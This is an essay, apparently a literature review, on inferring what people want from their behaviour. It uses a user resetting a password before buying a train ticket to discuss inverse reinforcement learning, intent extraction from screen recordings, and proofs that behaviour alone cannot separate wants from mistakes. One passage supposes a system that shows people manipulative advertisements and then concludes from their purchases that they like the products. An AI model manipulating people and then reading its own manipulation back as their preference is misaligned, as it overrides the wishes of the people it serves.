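Another approach is to cut a recording into stretches and infer a separate reward for each. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (Willibald and Lee, 2025) traces this approach to work by Michini and How in 2012. Willibald and Lee's system uses a few demonstrations to teach a robot to grasp and lock a box. For each stretch, it infers a region for the gripper to reach (the subgoal) and the forces the demonstrator normally applied on the way. The robot can then detect when a grasp is going wrong and switch to a recovery step.

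Ruth's switches between activities depend on what has already happened. She gives up typing her password after two failures, so an observer has to remember the first failure to predict what she does after the second. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) describes PRISM, a method that learns such patterns. A small neural network takes the record so far and outputs a probability for each of several aims. PRISM multiplies each probability by how likely the latest action is under that aim, as in Bayes' rule. It learns a reward function for each aim at the same time.

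Sheng and colleagues tested PRISM on a simulated agent that became more likely to turn back each time it hit a barrier, and the method learned to track this increase. They also used recordings of ten thirsty mice in a dark labyrinth. With a single aim, PRISM gave the mice's actual moves a typical probability of about 42 per cent. With three aims, which the researchers identified as finding water, going home and exploring, this rose to about 52 per cent. SWIRL, a 2025 method that uses a fixed number of past steps, reached about 48 per cent.

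The researchers have to choose the number of aims. On recordings of people operating a robot arm, predictions kept improving up to six aims, the largest number tested, but with more than four the stretches became too short to name. PRISM's aims also form a flat list. It could mark when Ruth switches between buying and resetting, but it can't represent the reset as a step towards the purchase.

*SPLASH!* (2025) avoids having to infer options by recording them directly. Researchers define a set of behaviours in advance, and people demonstrate a task by choosing among them. In a game of capture the flag, learning people's overall strategy took fewer demonstrations with this method than with recordings of their low-level actions. The method suits demonstrations that researchers set up, but no one will have defined Ruth's options before she uses her laptop.

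### The driver who loses the race

Cundy and Filan assume that people are better at carrying out their routines than at choosing between them. In the comments on the blog post, Steiner discusses the opposite case, where someone playing a racing game wants to win but drives badly and loses. An observer can't tell from a single race whether the player wanted to win but lacked skill, or drove as they meant to.

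Steiner suggests observing the player on many different drives. If the player runs wide at corners when racing, when practising alone and when following a friend, the observer can treat poor control as a trait of the player that doesn't depend on the goal. The observer can then look for a simple goal that, combined with poor control, explains the lost race. The obvious candidate is winning.

Some made-up numbers show why variety helps. Suppose the observer starts out thinking there is a 1 in 5 chance that a player has poor control, and a 1 in 20 chance that a player wants to leave the road on any particular kind of drive. If both explanations fit one bad race equally well, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of poor control. After bad results on four kinds of drive, the prior probability for poor control is still 1 in 5, because one weakness explains them all. The other explanation now requires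 four separate wishes, with a combined prior probability of 1 in 160,000, so the odds in favour of poor control rise to 32,000 to 1.

That calculation fails if the wishes are not separate. Someone who enjoys skidding has one wish that explains every drive, and the observer can't distinguish them from a bad driver by watching more drives of the same kind. The observer needs situations in which the two would behave differently. On a slow, easy course, for instance, an unskilled driver would probably stay on the road, while someone who liked skidding would still find a way to skid.

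Skill can also depend on the goal. A player who is calm in practice may panic in a race, so the practice drives would make them look more skilful than they are when racing. To know that the drives had different goals, the observer must also already have some idea of what the player wanted in each. Steiner suggests that the argument might work but doesn't show that it does. The argument also assumes that the simplest explanation is the right one, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity alone can't separate what people want from how well they pursue it.

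Ruth's case needs the same kind of data. Her log from the railway's site fits both a bad memory and a wish for new passwords. If the log also covered her bank, library and work accounts, and she failed to sign in to most of them, a bad memory would be the simpler explanation. Seeing what she does when she gets a password right would help even more, because someone who wanted new passwords would sometimes change one anyway.

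### What movements reveal about goals

The details of one movement are sometimes enough to show what a person wanted. In *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning*, Huang, Chao and colleagues (2019) studied videos of people cooking in a mock kitchen. In one example, a person moves a box of crackers into the storage area and then puts a bowl on the stove. The person may have wanted the crackers in storage, or the box may just have been in the way. A list of the person's actions would be the same in both cases.

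The researchers' program compares the path of the box with the shortest path for each purpose. Suppose the storage area begins 30 centimetres away, and the nearest place clear of the bowl's path is 50 centimetres away, inside the storage area. If the person carries the box to that place, they have moved it 20 centimetres further than storage required, but no further than clearing the way required. The program would infer that the box was in the way. It applies inverse planning to the movement to choose between two explanations at the level above.

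The test used 96 videos of 24 tasks. The program identified the complete goal exactly in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 26 per cent for the best method from earlier research. When the program could not consider that an object was in the way, it managed only 29 per cent. So the movements contained much information that the action labels had lost, although more than half of the answers were still wrong in some detail. Huang and colleagues also assume that the people in the videos move in a way that makes their purpose clear, which is reasonable for a demonstration but less so for Ruth, who isn't demonstrating anything.

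People's movements carry some of this information even when they aren't trying to communicate. *Communicative modulations of early action components support the prediction of distal goals* describes earlier research in which people reached for an object at one speed if they were going to place it carefully and at another if they were going to throw it into a large box. The speed of the reach was therefore a clue to what they would do next. A log that records only Ruth's clicks leaves out any similar clues in how she moves the pointer.

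Knowing someone's goal also changes what observers expect to see. McDonough, Parrotta and colleagues (2025), in *Observers translate information about other agents' higher-order goals into expectations*, ran three preregistered experiments, each with 54 people. Participants saw a hand near two objects, such as a donut and a hammer, and heard its owner say something like "I'm really hungry!" The hand reached forward and vanished partway, and participants clicked where they had last seen the fingertip. Each person did this 96 times.

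Participants' clicks were shifted towards the object that suited the goal. The effect was stronger when participants had to work out which object the person wanted than when they just listened, and more robust when the hand was heading between the two objects. No such shift appeared when the person said they were *not* hungry, so drawing attention to the food doesn't explain the effect. People seem to turn a goal like satisfying hunger into a prediction about the path of a hand, which is the translation between levels that these models describe. But the experiments concern how people watch others act, and don't show that people plan their own actions this way.

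### Planning well or describing people faithfully

Steiner sees two uses for context agents: helping a machine to plan and describing how people pursue their goals. For planning, the most exciting possibility is that a machine could learn useful contexts without human labels. But human contexts contain common sense. When a person decides to get some groceries, the contexts that follow include a trip to the shop but not a robbery next door. A machine has to learn its contexts from people to reproduce this common sense, which Steiner admits undermines the hope that it could learn them by itself.

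A model built for planning would also not need to include people's clumsier routines. It would send Ruth straight to the guest checkout, while a faithful model of her has to include the monthly reset. Steiner is more interested in faithful models, as a way to understand human values. He concedes that context agents don't seem well suited to the usual method of training one large system end to end.

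One commenter on the post doubted that the mind has separate contexts, and proposed a large "soup" of models that point to one another and work at different speeds. "I am in the store" stays active throughout the visit, while "I am looking for noodles" comes and goes, and a slower model covers both the shopping and the bus home. A context would then be a cluster of models that point mostly to each other, such as everything a person knows about chess strategy. On this view, Ruth's plan to go to York stays active all through the reset. Steiner agreed that this was more like human thought, and more powerful, but wanted a model that also matched how people *think* they think, because that would make it easier to check that an AI system's idea of "doing good" was the one people had in mind.

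Another commenter planned to model people as hierarchical planners and use Bayesian inference to find their goals and subgoals. Steiner asked how practical this would be with a large space of possible models of a person instead of a few hand-made goals. The commenter replied that the calculation is feasible for some types of model but not in general. They were still optimistic, because people from similar cultures have similar expectations about each other's goals and manage to infer those goals from a vast range of possibilities. The commenter thought the problem gets harder for both people and machines without those shared expectations.

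## Learning to name goals from records of computer use

Most of the methods above start from a theory of how people plan. Some researchers think a system could do without one and learn directly which goals go with which actions, if it trains on enough records of people using computers. They wouldn't have to model forgetting explicitly, for example, because the records would include many people who forget their passwords.

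The idea is older than today's language models. Botvinick and Plaut, in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, modelled everyday routines with a neural network that has no explicit hierarchy of plans. The network maps what is in front of a person directly to their next action, and its recurrent connections preserve the context. Powers and Plaut (2018), in *Learning the goal-structure of actions in a connectionist network without inverse planning*, applied a similar approach to watching other people. They point out that it isn't clear where people would get the list of possible goals that inverse planning needs.

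Their own network had no such list. It learned from past visual experience how movements usually continue, and they compared its predictions with the mouse movements of people who were also predicting a path. Both the people and the network tended to predict efficient routes at first, then adjusted quickly as the path unfolded. The network's adjustments reflected subgoals that nobody had given it. It had learned from experience something like the efficiency that inverse planners assume. But it predicted paths without naming goals, so for Ruth it would output the next movement of her pointer and not York.

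### One action predictor for each goal

A more cautious approach keeps the logic of inverse planning and replaces only the planner. In *GRAIL* (2026), Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky collect recordings of someone pursuing each goal on a list and train a separate policy to imitate each set. When a new, unfinished recording arrives, they measure how closely each policy's actions match the real ones:

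score(goal) = −(1/T) × Σ (action predicted by that goal's policy − actual action)²

Here T is the number of recorded steps, and the program picks the goal with the highest score. GRAIL's score compares the actions with what people with that goal have done before, whereas a planner-based likelihood compares them with what a sensible person would do.

Elhadad and colleagues describe someone who leaves home for either the grocery shop, to the northeast, or work, to the southeast. Two routes to the shop are equally short, but this person prefers the one that starts north and goes through a park. If they set off east, a planner assigns equal probability to the shop and work. A policy trained on their earlier walks assigns more to work, because they rarely start east when going to the shop.

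Ruth's password resets would work the same way. If the policy for buying tickets had learned from her last few purchases, it would predict a click on "Forgot password?" after two failed logins. That click would then no longer count as evidence against her wanting a ticket, even if the observer didn't know why she resets her password.

The researchers tested the park example on simulated walkers in a small grid with two goals. Given 20 to 40 per cent of a route, GRAIL identified the goal correctly every time. GRAQL, an earlier method that assumes optimal behaviour, scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about as good as guessing. In another test, the walkers kept making pointless turns. With four possible goals and 30 per cent of the route visible, the simplest version of GRAIL scored 1.00 and GRAQL 0.81. When the walkers took perfect shortest routes, GRAQL did better with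 two or four goals, though not with six, so assuming good planning is evidently still useful when the person does plan well.

All the walkers were programs, and the same programs produced the training and test routes. The results show that a policy can learn a fixed habit, but real people's habits may be less steady. GRAIL also needs a fixed list of goals and correctly labelled recordings, so somebody must already have worked out that Ruth was buying tickets. Unlike a planner, it would have little basis for inferring her goal if the railway switched to texted codes. Elhadad and colleagues did not test such changes.

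### Running task automation backwards

Researchers have already made large sets of labelled recordings to train software agents. In task automation, an agent receives an instruction such as "buy a ticket to York" and has to produce the clicks. In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2024) used the same data to do the reverse, giving a model the clicks and screenshots and having it write the instruction. This task is now called intent extraction. Because the model writes the goal as a sentence, it doesn't need a list of goals to choose from.

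Their colleagues at Google later built a version for models small enough to run on a phone, so that private recordings can stay there. Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models, Big Results*, found that small models miss a lot when they have to read a whole recording at once. They therefore split the work into two stages:

1. One model describes each step separately, using the steps just before and after it as context. It lists the important details on the screen and what the user did there.
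2. A second model reads all of these descriptions and writes the user's overall intent.

The first model tended to speculate about the user's purpose, which could mislead the second. The researchers gave the first model a separate field for its speculations and deleted that field before the second stage. The second model also learned to make things up, because its training answers often included details missing from the descriptions. Removing those details from the answers reduced the problem.

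To score the results, they used a measure called BiFact, which breaks the true intent and the predicted one into small facts. Suppose the true intent is "buy a ticket to York on the 10:15" and the system writes "buy a ticket to York and reset the password". Two of the three predicted facts are right, and the prediction covers two of the three true ones, so it scores 0.67 out of 1. These are the scores for two public datasets, one of websites and one of Android apps:

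| Method | Web | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, prompted to reason step by step | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Small model, trained on whole recordings | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Small model, two stages | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Large model, prompted to reason step by step | 0.73 | 0.63 |

The small model is Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B and the large one is Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024. On the web data, the two-stage method was clearly the best way to use the small model. Its lead over the large model is slight, given that scores vary by about 0.016 when BiFact rescores the same answers. The phone scores are lower partly because the phone labels are worse. On 100 phone recordings that experts relabeled, the two-stage method scored 0.70 against the experts' labels and 0.60 against the original ones.

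BiFact gives equal weight to mistakes that matter very differently to Ruth. Leaving out the 10:15 is a small mistake that an assistant could fix with one question. Listing the reset as something she wanted is the mistake Steinhardt and Evans warned about.

The datasets also contain few people in Ruth's position. The recordings are short, averaging about seven steps on the web and five or six on phones. Every web task takes place on a single site, so nobody had to leave the site to find a reset link in their email. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that real users move between apps and change their goals as they go.

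### Finding where one goal ends and the next begins

One morning Ruth buys a ticket, answers messages and reads the news, and her laptop records all of it as a single stream of actions. A system has to divide the stream before it can name the goals in it. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Act2Intention*, built a dataset of phone use around this problem, with three tasks. The first is to split a stream of actions into stretches and name the intention behind each one. The second is to predict the user's next intention from their earlier ones, the time and a profile of their habits. The third is to carry out an intention on the phone once the user has agreed to it.

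Training on the dataset raised the scores of four open models by an average of 32 points for naming intentions and 10 points for predicting the next one, on a 100-point measure of similarity in meaning. For the third task, showing an agent how the user had previously done something similar raised its share of correct steps by about 7 percentage points.

The best trained model found every boundary between intentions but scored only 50 at naming them. Most of its low-scoring answers were too general or left out details, and few were plainly wrong. The perfect score for boundaries is less impressive than it sounds because, in the real recordings, a new stretch begins whenever the user switches apps, and the descriptions the model reads include the app's name. Those descriptions also include a purpose for each action, written by another model, so some of the inference is done before the task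 begins.

The models did worse on ten people whose data the researchers had kept out of training. The same model's score for naming goals fell from 50 to 37, though another's fell only from 49 to 45. The models had apparently learned some habits of particular users as well as more general links between actions and goals.

Ninety volunteers supplied only 18 per cent of the dataset's intentions (13,149 of 72,511). A language model wrote the rest, about 30 per cent of them for profiles based on the volunteers and the others for invented people. A software agent then carried out the generated intentions on simulated phones. All the test data is real, and models did best when they trained on both real and generated data. A model trained only on data for the invented people found 96 per cent of the boundaries but scored just 35 at naming intentions.

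A system is also unlikely to learn much about forgetting from the generated data. The agent works from a written goal, and Yan and colleagues discarded the runs in which it appeared to fail. Examples of a person getting stuck, trying something else and giving up would be valuable for Ruth's observer, but this filter removes them.

One of their experiments suggests that naming goals can help with prediction. When a trained model saw a list of the user's earlier intentions, it put the next one in the right category 50 per cent of the time. When the researchers retrained it to work from descriptions of single actions instead, it was right 8.5 per cent of the time. Part of the difference is probably due to the length of the action records, which could run to 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

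### Learning from what the person does next

All of these methods need somebody to supply the goals for training. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having a model predict what a person will do next and checking the prediction against what the person did.

The researchers first need a record that a language model can read. Their program NAPsack collects screenshots, along with clicks and key presses when available. A model that can read images then writes captions such as "Clicked the 'Downloads' folder in the sidebar". The researchers applied NAPsack to four weeks of phone screenshots that 20 people had contributed to an earlier project in 2021. This produced about 360,000 captioned actions from 1,800 hours of screen time, each covering roughly 15 seconds.

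The predictor, LongNAP, learns from these captions as follows:

1. It takes in the last 16 actions and writes a brief note about what the person may be doing.
2. It uses the note to search a memory of its own past notes and observations about that person.
3. It revises its reasoning in the light of what it finds and predicts the next eight actions.
4. Another language model compares the prediction with the eight actions that followed and gives it a score from 0 to 1.

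LongNAP makes several attempts at each prediction during training. Reinforcement learning strengthens the reasoning and searches that led to higher scores, and the reasoning behind the best attempt goes into the memory.

If LongNAP had been running on Ruth's laptop, its memory might include a note from last month that she reset her password and then bought a train ticket. After her two failed attempts this month, LongNAP could retrieve that note and predict both the reset and the purchase. Her goal is nearly explicit in a note like "resets her password when she needs a train ticket", even though nobody labelled it.

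The researchers trained a separate model for each person on two weeks of data and tested it on the fourth week. LongNAP's predictions scored 0.38 on average. The same underlying model scored 0.21 after ordinary training on the captions, and a larger Gemini model scored 0.27 at best when prompted. LongNAP's average fell to 0.30 without the written reasoning and 0.32 without the memory.

The researchers count a predicted sequence as well aligned if it scores at least 0.5, which means that it broadly shares the actual sequence's actions, though details and order may differ. LongNAP reached that score in 17.1 per cent of all its predictions, and in 26 per cent of the tenth where it was most confident. These rates are too low for an assistant to rely on, but predicting eight actions in a row is hard when the person could do almost anything on their phone. Longer training would probably help, because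 the scores were still rising when the researchers ran out of budget.

However, LongNAP predicts captions written by another model, not the taps or key presses themselves. To check the captions, Shaikh and colleagues compared them with human descriptions of three sessions on a computer. The captions scored 0.70 for similarity when NAPsack had the clicks and key presses, and 0.60 when it had only screenshots, which were all the phone data contained. Any mistake in a caption becomes part of what LongNAP learns to predict, and the captions omit some facts. In Ruth's case, a screenshot of the password box would show a row of dots, so it couldn't reveal whether she had typed the same wrong password twice or tried two different ones.

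Most of the captions are also below the level of goals in the four-level scheme described earlier, so a goal is most likely to appear in the written reasoning. But the training rewards this reasoning only when it leads to good predictions, and the researchers did not check whether it was true. During training, the notes that LongNAP used for searching shrank to about ten tokens. One was "ice cream salted caramel youtube", which works well as a search query but gives little information about what the person wanted.

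Watching what someone does next can test a stated goal if the watching lasts long enough. While Ruth is on the reset page, "she wants a new password" and "she wants to go to York" predict the same next few clicks. The predictions differ once she has signed in, because someone who only wanted a new password would stop there. Eight captions cover about two minutes, which might be enough to reach that point but would be far too short for a goal that takes days, such as planning a holiday.

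### How anyone knows that the goal is right

Cohen et al. and Yan et al. both score a system by comparing its answer with a reference answer. The score means little if the reference is wrong, and researchers can't check the reference by observing a person's goal directly. They have used three kinds of reference: the task they gave the participant, another person's guess based on the record, and the user's own statement of their goal.

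Berkovitch and colleagues compared the first two. Two language-technology specialists read 50 web records and 50 phone records, and wrote down what they thought each user was trying to do. Two descriptions counted as a match if any reasonable way of completing either one would also complete the other. "Purchase the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" does not match "Purchase a train ticket to Edinburgh", because buying a later ticket completes only the second.

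The specialists' descriptions matched the assigned task in 80 per cent of the web records and 76 per cent of the phone records. They matched each other in 81 per cent of the web records and 94 per cent of the phone records. In roughly a fifth of the phone records, the specialists agreed on a description that did not fully match the task, so agreement between observers is weak evidence that they have found the goal. Cohen and colleagues cite the 80 and 76 per cent figures as the rate at which people's descriptions matched each other, and suggest treating them as a practical upper limit for any system.

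Most of the mismatches on phones arose because the specialists' descriptions were too general, and often the record didn't contain enough information for a more specific one. One participant had to turn on the Wi-Fi, but it was already on, so a specialist might reasonably conclude that the participant only wanted to see the settings. On a website, someone had to book a truck with 12-inch wheels. The only truck that qualified was also the cheapest, and both specialists wrote that the user wanted the cheapest truck. Cohen and colleagues describe a similar case, where the task was to delete all emails from a particular sender. There were none, so the record contains no sign that the person wanted to delete anything.

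A better model could not recover these goals from the records, although it might guess some of them from knowing which tasks researchers like to set. A system could beat the specialists this way without understanding users any better. The proofs in the next section concern a deeper form of the problem, which remains even when an observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

The specialists also had unusually clean records. Berkovitch and colleagues had rejected about 5 per cent of the web examples and 17 per cent of the phone examples, including those in which the user had not completed the task. If Ruth had given up after her second failed password, they would have rejected her record.

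When researchers assign tasks, they know exactly what they asked for, but the participants may not care about the outcome. Someone told to find a train to York has no appointment there and probably doesn't have to deal with obstacles like a forgotten password. The recording shows how people carry out a request, which may differ from how they pursue something they want.

Outside observers can guess the goal behind any recording, including one of somebody's ordinary life. But they fill gaps with whatever seems most likely, as the specialists did with the cheapest truck, and a system that learns from their guesses will learn the same assumptions. Observers also have to choose how general a goal to name. Yang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) note in *FC-MIR* that one record can fit several intents at different levels of generality. "Buy a ticket", "get to York" and "visit a friend" might all be true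 of Ruth, and a test with a single reference answer would mark two of them wrong or only partly right.

What users say as they work can help explain what they do on screen. For *GUIDE* (2026), a benchmark by researchers at KAIST, Google and other institutions, novices talked through what they were doing as they used ten programs. The 120 recorded demonstrations total 67.5 hours. If Ruth muttered "I've forgotten it again" during such a session, her remark would settle a question that might remain open after years of recorded clicks. The researchers also found that giving AI models information about the user raised their accuracy at predicting what help the user needed by up to 50.2 percentage points.

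But what people say depends on when and how someone asks. Each time the volunteers for Act2Intention switched apps, a box appeared on the screen and they typed a short description of what they wanted to do in the new app. The phone's manufacturer then tidied these descriptions into concise tasks. If Ruth were buying her ticket on a phone and switched to her mail app for the reset link, she might well type "reset my password". Her answer would be truthful, but the dataset would record the reset as a separate goal, with nothing to connect it to the ticket.

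## The argument that behaviour alone cannot settle what someone wants

Longer and cleaner records would fix some of the problems with naming goals. To isolate what would remain, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped pioneer the training of AI systems on human feedback, imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Ruth's table would cover her responses to every website she might visit and every question anyone might ask her. The observer must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano calls this the *easy goal inference problem* because the observer is never short of data or computing time. He thinks it remains wide open.

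### Why perfect prediction isn't enough

A perfectly accurate model of Ruth would predict that she forgets her password, fails twice and clicks "Forgot password?". An assistant that copied this predicted behaviour would do the same. To do better than Ruth, the assistant has to identify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. Christiano calls the model of a person's errors "the main affair" because it determines which behaviour the assistant should keep.

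Engineers can't learn this error model by training for accurate predictions in the usual way, because a model of Ruth as forgetful and a model of Ruth as fond of resetting passwords could predict the same clicks. Christiano also doubts that describing how people fall short of rationality would be any easier than describing everything they do. Even a principled theory might give the wrong answer. He thinks the most likely principled account of what the human brain is optimizing would be something like reproductive success, which wouldn't help an assistant on a railway website work out what Ruth wants.

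Christiano suspects that cognitive science will eventually show that the question "wasn't well defined". *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) supports this suspicion. It says that people construct preferences from their memories, social surroundings and sense of who they are, and it criticizes IRL for assuming a fixed reward function. Ruth's wish for a ticket is definite enough on either view, but she may have no settled opinion on how much travelling a good job is worth until someone asks her.

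### Every goal fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann formalise the problem by describing a person as a *planner–reward pair*, (p, R). The pair fits a policy π if the planner p turns the reward function R into π, written p(R) = π. They prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π.

To prove this for any policy π and any reward function R, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

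So Ruth's behaviour fits a wish to visit York, a wish to avoid York and a wish to collect password-reset emails. Watching her in more situations would help if we knew she planned perfectly, because an observer who sees a perfect planner in enough different environments can work out its reward function, apart from harmless changes such as doubling every score. When the planner is unknown, each new observation only adds an entry to the table that p returns, so it doesn't rule out any of these wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

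An assistant that doesn't know R can't simply play safe either. *Regret* is the gap between the best result available under a reward function and the result that a policy gets:

Reg(π, R) = (value of the best policy under R) − (value of π under R)

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy π the assistant follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible:

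max<sub>R</sub> Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max<sub>π′, R</sub> Reg(π′, R)

We can see why from the reward function with the widest gap in value between the best and worst policies. The value of the assistant's policy lies somewhere in that gap. If it is in the lower half, the policy's regret is at least half the gap. If it is in the upper half, reversing the sign of every reward swaps the best and worst policies and puts it in the lower half.

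Suppose that buying the ticket is worth 1 if Ruth wants to go to York and −1 if she wants to stay away. Blocking the purchase has the opposite values, and doing nothing is worth 0. An assistant that buys the ticket has a regret of either 0 or 2. One that does nothing has a regret of 1 in both cases, which is half of the worst possible regret and the lowest that any choice can guarantee. This bound concerns the worst case, though. Most people would bet that someone buying a ticket to York wants to go there, but that bet relies on an assumption about Ruth's planner.

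The same ambiguity can hide manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system might show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from their purchases that they like the products. If the railway's site pressured Ruth into buying insurance, her purchase would fit both a wish for insurance and a planner that gives way under pressure. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding someone's wishes as putting them in a situation where their behaviour has high regret by their own reward function. An observer must already know that reward function to apply the definition.

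### Three bad explanations of Ruth

Some planners that fit are very odd, so a natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann answer this with three *degenerate pairs*, which are easy to build from any policy and are useless as accounts of what someone wants. Applied to Ruth, they look like this:

| Pair | What Ruth wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| By rote: (p<sub>π</sub>, 0) | Nothing. Every action scores 0. | She follows a fixed table of responses and would follow it whatever she wanted. |
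| Key by key: (p<sub>g</sub>, R<sub>π</sub>) | Exactly the key press or click she makes. It scores 1 and every other action scores 0. | She takes the action with the highest immediate score. |
| In reverse: (−p<sub>g</sub>, −R<sub>π</sub>) | To avoid the key press or click she makes. It scores −1 and every other action scores 0. | She takes the action with the lowest immediate score. |

All three pairs predict the same clicks, including a click on "Forgot password?" after two failed passwords. In the first pair, that click is the next entry in the table. In the second, it is the only action worth anything to her. In the third, she picks it because it is the action she least wants.

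These explanations of Ruth's key presses imply very different things for an assistant to do. If Ruth acts by rote, nothing the assistant does matters to her. If she wants each key press for itself, she is already doing everything perfectly and the assistant can only copy her. If she plans in reverse, the assistant should press any key except the one she would have pressed. Armstrong said in a short talk that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", in which every decision anyone makes is the best they could have made. The key-by-key pair is an explanation of this kind.

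### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't remove them

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument has three steps:

1. Take any pair that fits Ruth's policy. A short extra instruction, "run p on R", turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy.
2. A few more short instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the key-by-key pair, they amount to "score an action 1 if the policy picks it and 0 otherwise, then choose the highest score".
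3. No pair that fits can therefore be simpler than the degenerate pairs by more than the length of these instructions.

Suppose the shortest program for Ruth's real wants and real planner is 1,000,000 bits long and the extra instructions take 200 bits. Then each of the three bad explanations takes at most 1,000,200 bits, and may take far fewer.

The three pairs provably fit the policy, but the result about their simplicity holds only for programming languages that can express the extra instructions briefly. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for Ruth's true wants and planner, while every other pair requires an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann want to exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The assumption that the extra instructions are short seems safe for ordinary languages, where finding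 the highest score takes little more than a loop and a comparison.

A larger gap in the argument is that the proof shows the bad explanations are almost as simple as the simplest one, but not that they are simpler than the right one. A standard way to favour simplicity is to halve an explanation's prior probability for every extra bit, which makes an explanation about a million times as likely as one just 20 bits longer. If Ruth's real wants and planner were also the shortest way to generate her behaviour, this rule could still pick them out, although a 20-bit difference might disappear in a different language.

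Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the right pair is much more complicated than the simplest ones. They note that it has to include the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But human behaviour is complicated too, so this doesn't show that the right pair is more complicated than the behaviour.

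Their better argument is that people's judgements about rationality depend on things outside the behaviour. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If observers can divide the same behaviour into wants and mistakes in several sensible ways, choosing between those ways takes extra information. The conjecture is therefore plausible but unproved.

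The reverse of the right explanation is harder to rule out. For any pair (p, R) that fits, Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner −p that treats every reward function as its negative. The pair (−p, −R) then fits too, because the two minus signs cancel. On this account, Ruth wants to avoid getting a ticket to York and is very bad at avoiding it. The account describes her forgetfulness, her habits and everything else about her in the same detail as before. The two explanations therefore differ in length by only about a pair of minus signs, and the choice of language could easily decide which is shorter.

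Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help much. The by-rote pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. The other two are slow if the planner runs the policy again to score each possible action, but a planner with access to the code that computes the rewards can avoid this and run the policy only once. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated excludes all three pairs, but it still allows a new pair in which Ruth acts by rote in half of all situations and wants each key press in the rest.

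Scientists can mostly cope with rival theories that make identical predictions, because they can use either one. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong explains why preferences are different. Two accounts of what Ruth wants can agree about everything she will ever do and still imply that an assistant should do opposite things.

### Assumptions that people share

People constantly infer what others want, and they often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that nobody could derive from behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions*. One example is that people forget passwords and hardly anyone resets one for its own sake, which is enough to settle Ruth's case.

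Armstrong gives another example in *Three Anchorings: Number, Attitude, and Taste*. In a well-known experiment, people consider the last two digits of their social security number and then say what they would pay for some chocolates. People with higher digits offer more. Armstrong imagines two variations, in which people offer less because the seller is rude or because the chocolates taste disgusting. He didn't run these two experiments, but his predictions are easy to believe. Almost everyone calls the effect of the digits a bias and the effect of the taste a preference, and Armstrong expects people to disagree about the rude seller. In all three cases, changing one detail changes the price, so the difference has to come from what people already think a sensible person would care about.

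The main point still stands under this reply, since the assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the record. But the problem looks more manageable, because a few assumptions might be enough to infer many preferences. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic scenario in which people label a few examples for an algorithm, such as "this is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational". Those labels give the algorithm a rough idea of what a preference is. It can then treat psychology papers, novels and Wikipedia as information about preferences and learn the rest from them.

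In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled in the brain for a few labels to separate them. The algorithm learns the labelled examples but goes wrong on new cases, and each correction improves it only slightly. Making it more intelligent wouldn't help, because its categories would still be wrong. Armstrong doesn't claim to know which scenario is true.

How much an observer can learn depends on how strong the assumptions are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well. One mild assumption is that the learner has *no regret*, meaning that the average gap between their results and the best possible results shrinks towards zero over time. Under this assumption, an observer can generally learn only which action the learner prefers in each state. The observer might learn that Ruth would rather reset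 her password than guess it a third time, but not how strongly she prefers this or how she ranks her other options.

Behaviour reveals much more if we assume that people choose by softmax. They would then make small mistakes more often than large ones, so the frequency of each mistake would show how bad the person thinks it is. With this assumption, the researchers could bound the error in the inferred reward function based on how often the learner visited each state. But they note that a perfect softmax chooser would have to know the exact value of every action, which real people don't.

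### Evidence from speech and from the brain

Asking Ruth is the simplest way to find out what she wants, but her answer doesn't settle the question by itself. Christiano's table already includes her answer to every question, and those answers are actions like any others. If she says "I want to go to York", the key-by-key explanation is that she wanted to say those words. LaCroix could still be right to argue, in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, that AI systems can't be robustly aligned with human values without linguistic communication.

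This sounds absurd because people normally assume that others mean what they say. Armstrong gives the exception of a dishonest politician, whose speeches are better evidence of the politician's aims than of their beliefs. An algorithm that treated all human writing this way could predict every word and learn nothing about anyone's preferences. If we assume that Ruth is usually sincere, one sentence from her can be more useful than months of key presses.

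A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. People tend to be less impatient when they say what they want than when they act, for example, so the difference might expose a bias. If Ruth approves of a password manager but never sets one up, her approval may be a better guide to what she wants than her behaviour. The comparison could let an observer make fewer assumptions, although the commenter agreed that someone would still have to label some things as biases.

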